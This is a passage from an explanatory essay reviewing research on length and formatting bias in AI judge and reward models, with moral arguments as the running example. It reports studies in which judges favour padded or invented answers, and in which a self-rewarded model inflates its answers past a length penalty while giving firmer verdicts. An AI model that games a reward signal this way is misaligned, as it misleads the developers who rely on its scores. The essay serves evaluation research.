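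The researcher can also rule out this explanation by saying in the prompt that one program wrote both versions from the same notes, so that length is no evidence of care. Without such a statement, a small shift could have more than one explanation, and it could reasonably be downward. Someone who writes four hundred words about a single reason may not have a second, just as the teacher who praised James's punctuality probably had nothing good to say about his mathematics.

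A longer version can also justify a small rise in credence by preventing misreadings. Suppose a model reaches 0.65 when it understands the argument, but fails to understand the forty-word version in one trial out of five and stays at 0.5 in those trials. Its average credence after the short version will be 0.62, and a longer version that it always understands can properly raise the average to 0.65. The researcher can check for this by having the model state the argument's reason in one sentence before it gives a credence. If it states the same reason for both versions, the longer one has not improved its understanding.

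### Padding in models that grade answers

Most of the evidence on length comes from models that grade answers to questions, and very little of it concerns moral arguments. All the model studies in this section circulated as preprints, though at least two have also been through review.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt that could produce the first contrast by having a model lengthen an answer with relevant sentences that add no new information. Someone still has to check the output, because a padded version that includes a new example is a different argument.

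*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models on fifty pairs of answers in which one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A fair judge should have called each pair a tie. Each model's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five models are more than a year old.

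Fifty pairs are too few to support Soumik's reading of Claude's score as a preference for concise answers. If Claude never called a tie, it chose the shorter answer 28 times and the longer one 22 times, and fifty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about half the time. The scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much harder to attribute to chance.

Soumik also made 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one. All five judges preferred the complete answer, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00. A judge that favored short answers regardless of content would have failed this test. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it but failed the other test, as expected of a judge that credits both content and length.

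Padding can also change the explanation that accompanies a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) padded one of two answers with fluent but redundant text and gave both to five open models. With an ordinary prompt, 4% to 11% of the verdicts' weight moved to the padded side, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding. The explanations changed even where the verdict stayed the same. A model's explanation for preferring the longer argument is therefore weak evidence that it found better reasons there.

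Length is also easy to confuse with layout. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same answer in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two human annotators shown thirty of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. Longer answers tend to have more headings, so a test of length should keep the formatting fixed. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searched for biases nobody had listed in advance, using a program that rewrote wrong answers in various styles and checked which rewrites fooled a judge. It found dozens in small models, including a preference for novel information, and Lai and colleagues report that added length did not cause these effects. The number of biases fell from 48 in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 19 in one with 14 billion.

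### When developers correct for length

Developers use the scores a reward model gives to answers to train another model to produce high-scoring ones, so any preference for length in the scores can pass into that model. In *One Bias After Another* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where they could check which answers were right.

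For each problem they wrote a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a wordier correct one of about 477. They counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, a rate that should be the same for both correct answers. An older model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but often chose it when it was wordy, so its apparent skill on the wordy answers was a preference for length.

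Several newer models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for wordy answers, and had overcorrected.

The table above shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer finds that a judge adds 0.77 to the log-odds for text ten times as long, so she subtracts 0.77 from every such text. This fully corrects that judge. If she applies the same correction to an unbiased judge, the padded argument falls to 0.46 and the argument with two independent reasons falls to 0.62. The second good reason then leaves the case less credible than the first reason alone, which scored 0.65. Since Soumik's judges varied from a strong preference for length to perhaps none, any single correction would be wrong for some of them.

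Fein and colleagues used a more selective method. They recorded a reward model's internal activity on wordy and concise correct answers, took the average difference as the direction that represents wordiness, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This narrowed the gap in both kinds of model, and average accuracy on a broad benchmark hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 69.3%. On a separate set of mathematics problems, where each model picked the best of 64 answers, accuracy went from 62.1% to 62.8%.

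Their results also show why a correlation between score and length is poor evidence of bias. On the broad benchmark, one of the overcorrected models gave higher scores to longer answers, with a rank correlation of 0.267, even though it penalised wordiness when correctness was held fixed. Longer answers can be better answers, and a judge that scores them higher for that reason will produce a positive correlation without any bias. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where nobody can verify the answer.

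### Informative, but false

Equalising length doesn't remove every fault that looks like length bias. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge two answers to a question about a picture. They defined informativeness as how much an answer adds to a minimal reply through explanations, facts, context or examples. One question was about the name of a park. One answer correctly gave no name because the picture showed none, and the other invented a name and claimed it was on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, said the picture showed no name.

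GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one. This 59-point gap shrank to 44.6 points when Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length. For such pairs, the gap was between 26 and 45.5 points across four models and two benchmarks.

Part of such a gap could be rational. Annotators preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs in one benchmark, so a judge that couldn't see the picture well would be right to favour the more informative answer. The same defence of length as a cue applied in the human experiments, and it has the same limit here, because the models could usually answer the question correctly on their own and didn't need a rough cue.

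Zou and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the judge wrote its own answer and used it as a reference. In the second, the judge corrected both candidate answers against the picture and merged them into one reference.

| GPT-4o as judge | Agreement when people preferred the more informative answer | Agreement when they preferred the less informative one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 85.3% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
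| Its own answer as reference | 80.7% | 31.8% | 65.1% |
| Corrected candidates as reference | 90.1% | 45.3% | 75.8% |

The first remedy made the judge reject true details only because its own answer hadn't mentioned them, and overall agreement fell. The same could happen with moral arguments. A model that first lists its own reasons about battery cages, then marks an essay against the list, will give least credit to the considerations it hadn't thought of, which are the ones it could learn most from. Under the second remedy, the judge keeps each new detail and checks it. For an essay on hens, this would mean checking whether the experiments exist and support the sentence that mentions them.

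Good elaboration often includes doubts and concessions, and reward models seem to undervalue these too. Fein and colleagues found that the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A model may therefore mark down a writer for admitting that she is unsure how much hens suffer, regardless of how good her argument is.

### Has anyone tested length in moral disputes?

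Nobody seems to have published a test that lengthens a moral argument without changing its content and measures how much a model's verdict changes, though several studies come close.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) asked models to answer moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented a persuasive argument for a particular point on the scale. Every argument was one or two sentences long, so the study did not test the effect of length. The design would suit a length test well, though, because in one condition the model sees a reminder of its earlier answer but no argument, which separates the effect of an argument from the effect of being asked again. A researcher would only have to add the five longer versions.

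Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, compared four models' rankings of arguments in online debates with rankings from a formal theory. The theory scores an argument by the arguments that attack and support it, and counts a weak rebuttal for less than a strong one. With a plain prompt, the rank correlation was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments, 0.26 for the next, 0.11 for the third and 0.24 for the longest. The models agreed with the theory most on the shortest arguments, which Sanayei and colleagues call a length bias, but this doesn't mean that the models preferred long arguments. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.69 in every quarter.

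The theory is also an odd standard for credence. It gives all arguments the same starting weight, so two arguments with no attackers or supporters get the same score regardless of their content. A model that ranked one above the other because it gave a better reason would be penalized.

Studies of persuasion vary length more directly but let the content vary with it. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) limited how many tokens a persuading model could use and found that longer messages changed more answers, especially on objective questions. A persuader with more room can give more reasons, so either a rational response or a length bias could explain the result.

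Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had a better way to tell the two apart. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and a user then challenged each answer with another model's full reasoning, half the sentences of that reasoning, or just the bare answer. The original answer was right in about half the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest. The models gave way more often to detailed reasoning, even when it led to a wrong answer. That alone isn't irrational, because a reader who can't fully check an argument must sometimes yield to a bad one. The test is whether added reasoning raises the rate at which a model gives way to correct challenges more than the rate for wrong ones. If it raises both rates equally, the model is responding to the presence of reasoning without using it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

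The models in that study were also persuaded more easily when a user challenged them in conversation than when they saw the same two answers side by side. A test of moral arguments should therefore present them as texts by third parties, so that deference to the user isn't mistaken for an effect of length. Models that are good at the task can still show either effect. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), which used probability problems, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers but became highly vulnerable when a wrong answer came with a misleading justification.

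### A model that trained on its own judgments

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a preprint by De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), comes closest to showing what happens when a model's judgments about which moral arguments are good shape its verdicts. They rewarded a small model, Gemma-4 4B, for arguments that it judged to be good itself, hoping that arguing better would lead to judging better.

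The training material was 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program checked that a person could fulfil either of the two duties in each dilemma but not both. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of answers in both orders, and each answer got a strength score based on these 56 comparisons.

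Left alone, the model scored its longer answers higher. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its group gained 0.30 standard deviations in reward. This may not all have been bias, since nobody held the content fixed and the longer answers may have been better. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

reward = strength − 0.30 × (length − group average) / group standard deviation

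With the penalty, the preference for length almost vanished (−0.04), yet the answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words during training.

The penalty compares each answer only with the seven others in its group, so it does nothing to stop the whole group from growing. If the eight answers average 780 words with a standard deviation of 100, an answer of 880 words loses 0.30. If training then makes all eight answers 298 words longer, the same answer has 1,178 words and still loses 0.30. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues see the growth as a side effect of the style the judge rewarded and of applying the training signal only to the visible answer, not to the model's preliminary reasoning, which shrank from 392 words to 265.

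The additional words do not seem to reflect more weighing of reasons. "Must" and "should" became much more common, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. Counting such words is a crude way to count reasons, because a writer can give a reason without using "because". Still, the trend towards firmer verdicts with fewer concessions appeared under all five ethical theories.

The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from outside its training. The rates below are for the original model and the trained one.

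| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a situation | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable, from five choices | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row is like the padding contrast, because the order of two options is not evidence of which is right. The model improved a great deal on it. The second row is like the contrast between opposite sides. If only one party to a quarrel can be in the right, and both versions contain the same facts, a model that gives the narrator a credence of 0.7 in each version has credences that add up to 1.4. Training hardly changed how often the model sided with both parties.

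The figures for framing come from the model's own scoring of its replies. When a larger model, Gemma-4 31B, did the scoring, the original model's rate of accepting the user's framing was 54.3% instead of 5.2%, but the rate still rose after training, by 4.3 points. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size. The fall of 3.1 points on fables doesn't depend on a judge, and its 95% interval runs from −4.8 to −1.5.

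De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the premise that takes the least effort to find, which is the one the user supplied. Without any training, putting four chosen examples in the prompt cut the original model's order changes to 2.1% and its siding with both narrators to 26.8%, but raised its acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. The study covers one small model, and no human read the trained model's arguments. Each version was trained only once, although two variants of the training gave the same split between consistency and the other measures.

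### What the contrasts cannot certify

A model that passed every contrast could still give doubtful verdicts. Two judges could both update correctly on each kind of elaboration but start from very different credences that battery cages are wrong. One might start at 0.02, because it gives almost no weight to the suffering of birds, and the other at 0.90. After two independent reasons, the first would be at 0.07 and the second at 0.97. They would still disagree sharply about cages, though neither has a length bias.

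The contrasts also test only how the shifts compare with one another, so they can't show whether a judge that gave the reason a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.86 was too cautious or right.

Benchmarks with set answers provide an imperfect outside check. Fables have an accepted moral, but the benchmark allows only one reading of each. The framing test counts accepting the user's framing as a failure, though sometimes it isn't. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out that their logic program confirms only that two duties conflict. It cannot represent that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, and many dilemmas depend on such priorities.

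Inconsistency sets a lower limit on error. If each ambiguous scenario has one right answer, a model that changes its verdict when the options swap places is wrong in one of the two trials. An inconsistency rate of 14.3% therefore means that at least 7.2% of its verdicts are wrong, and a rate of 6.6% lowers that minimum to 3.3%. The share of wrong verdicts may still have stayed the same, or risen, as it did on the fables.
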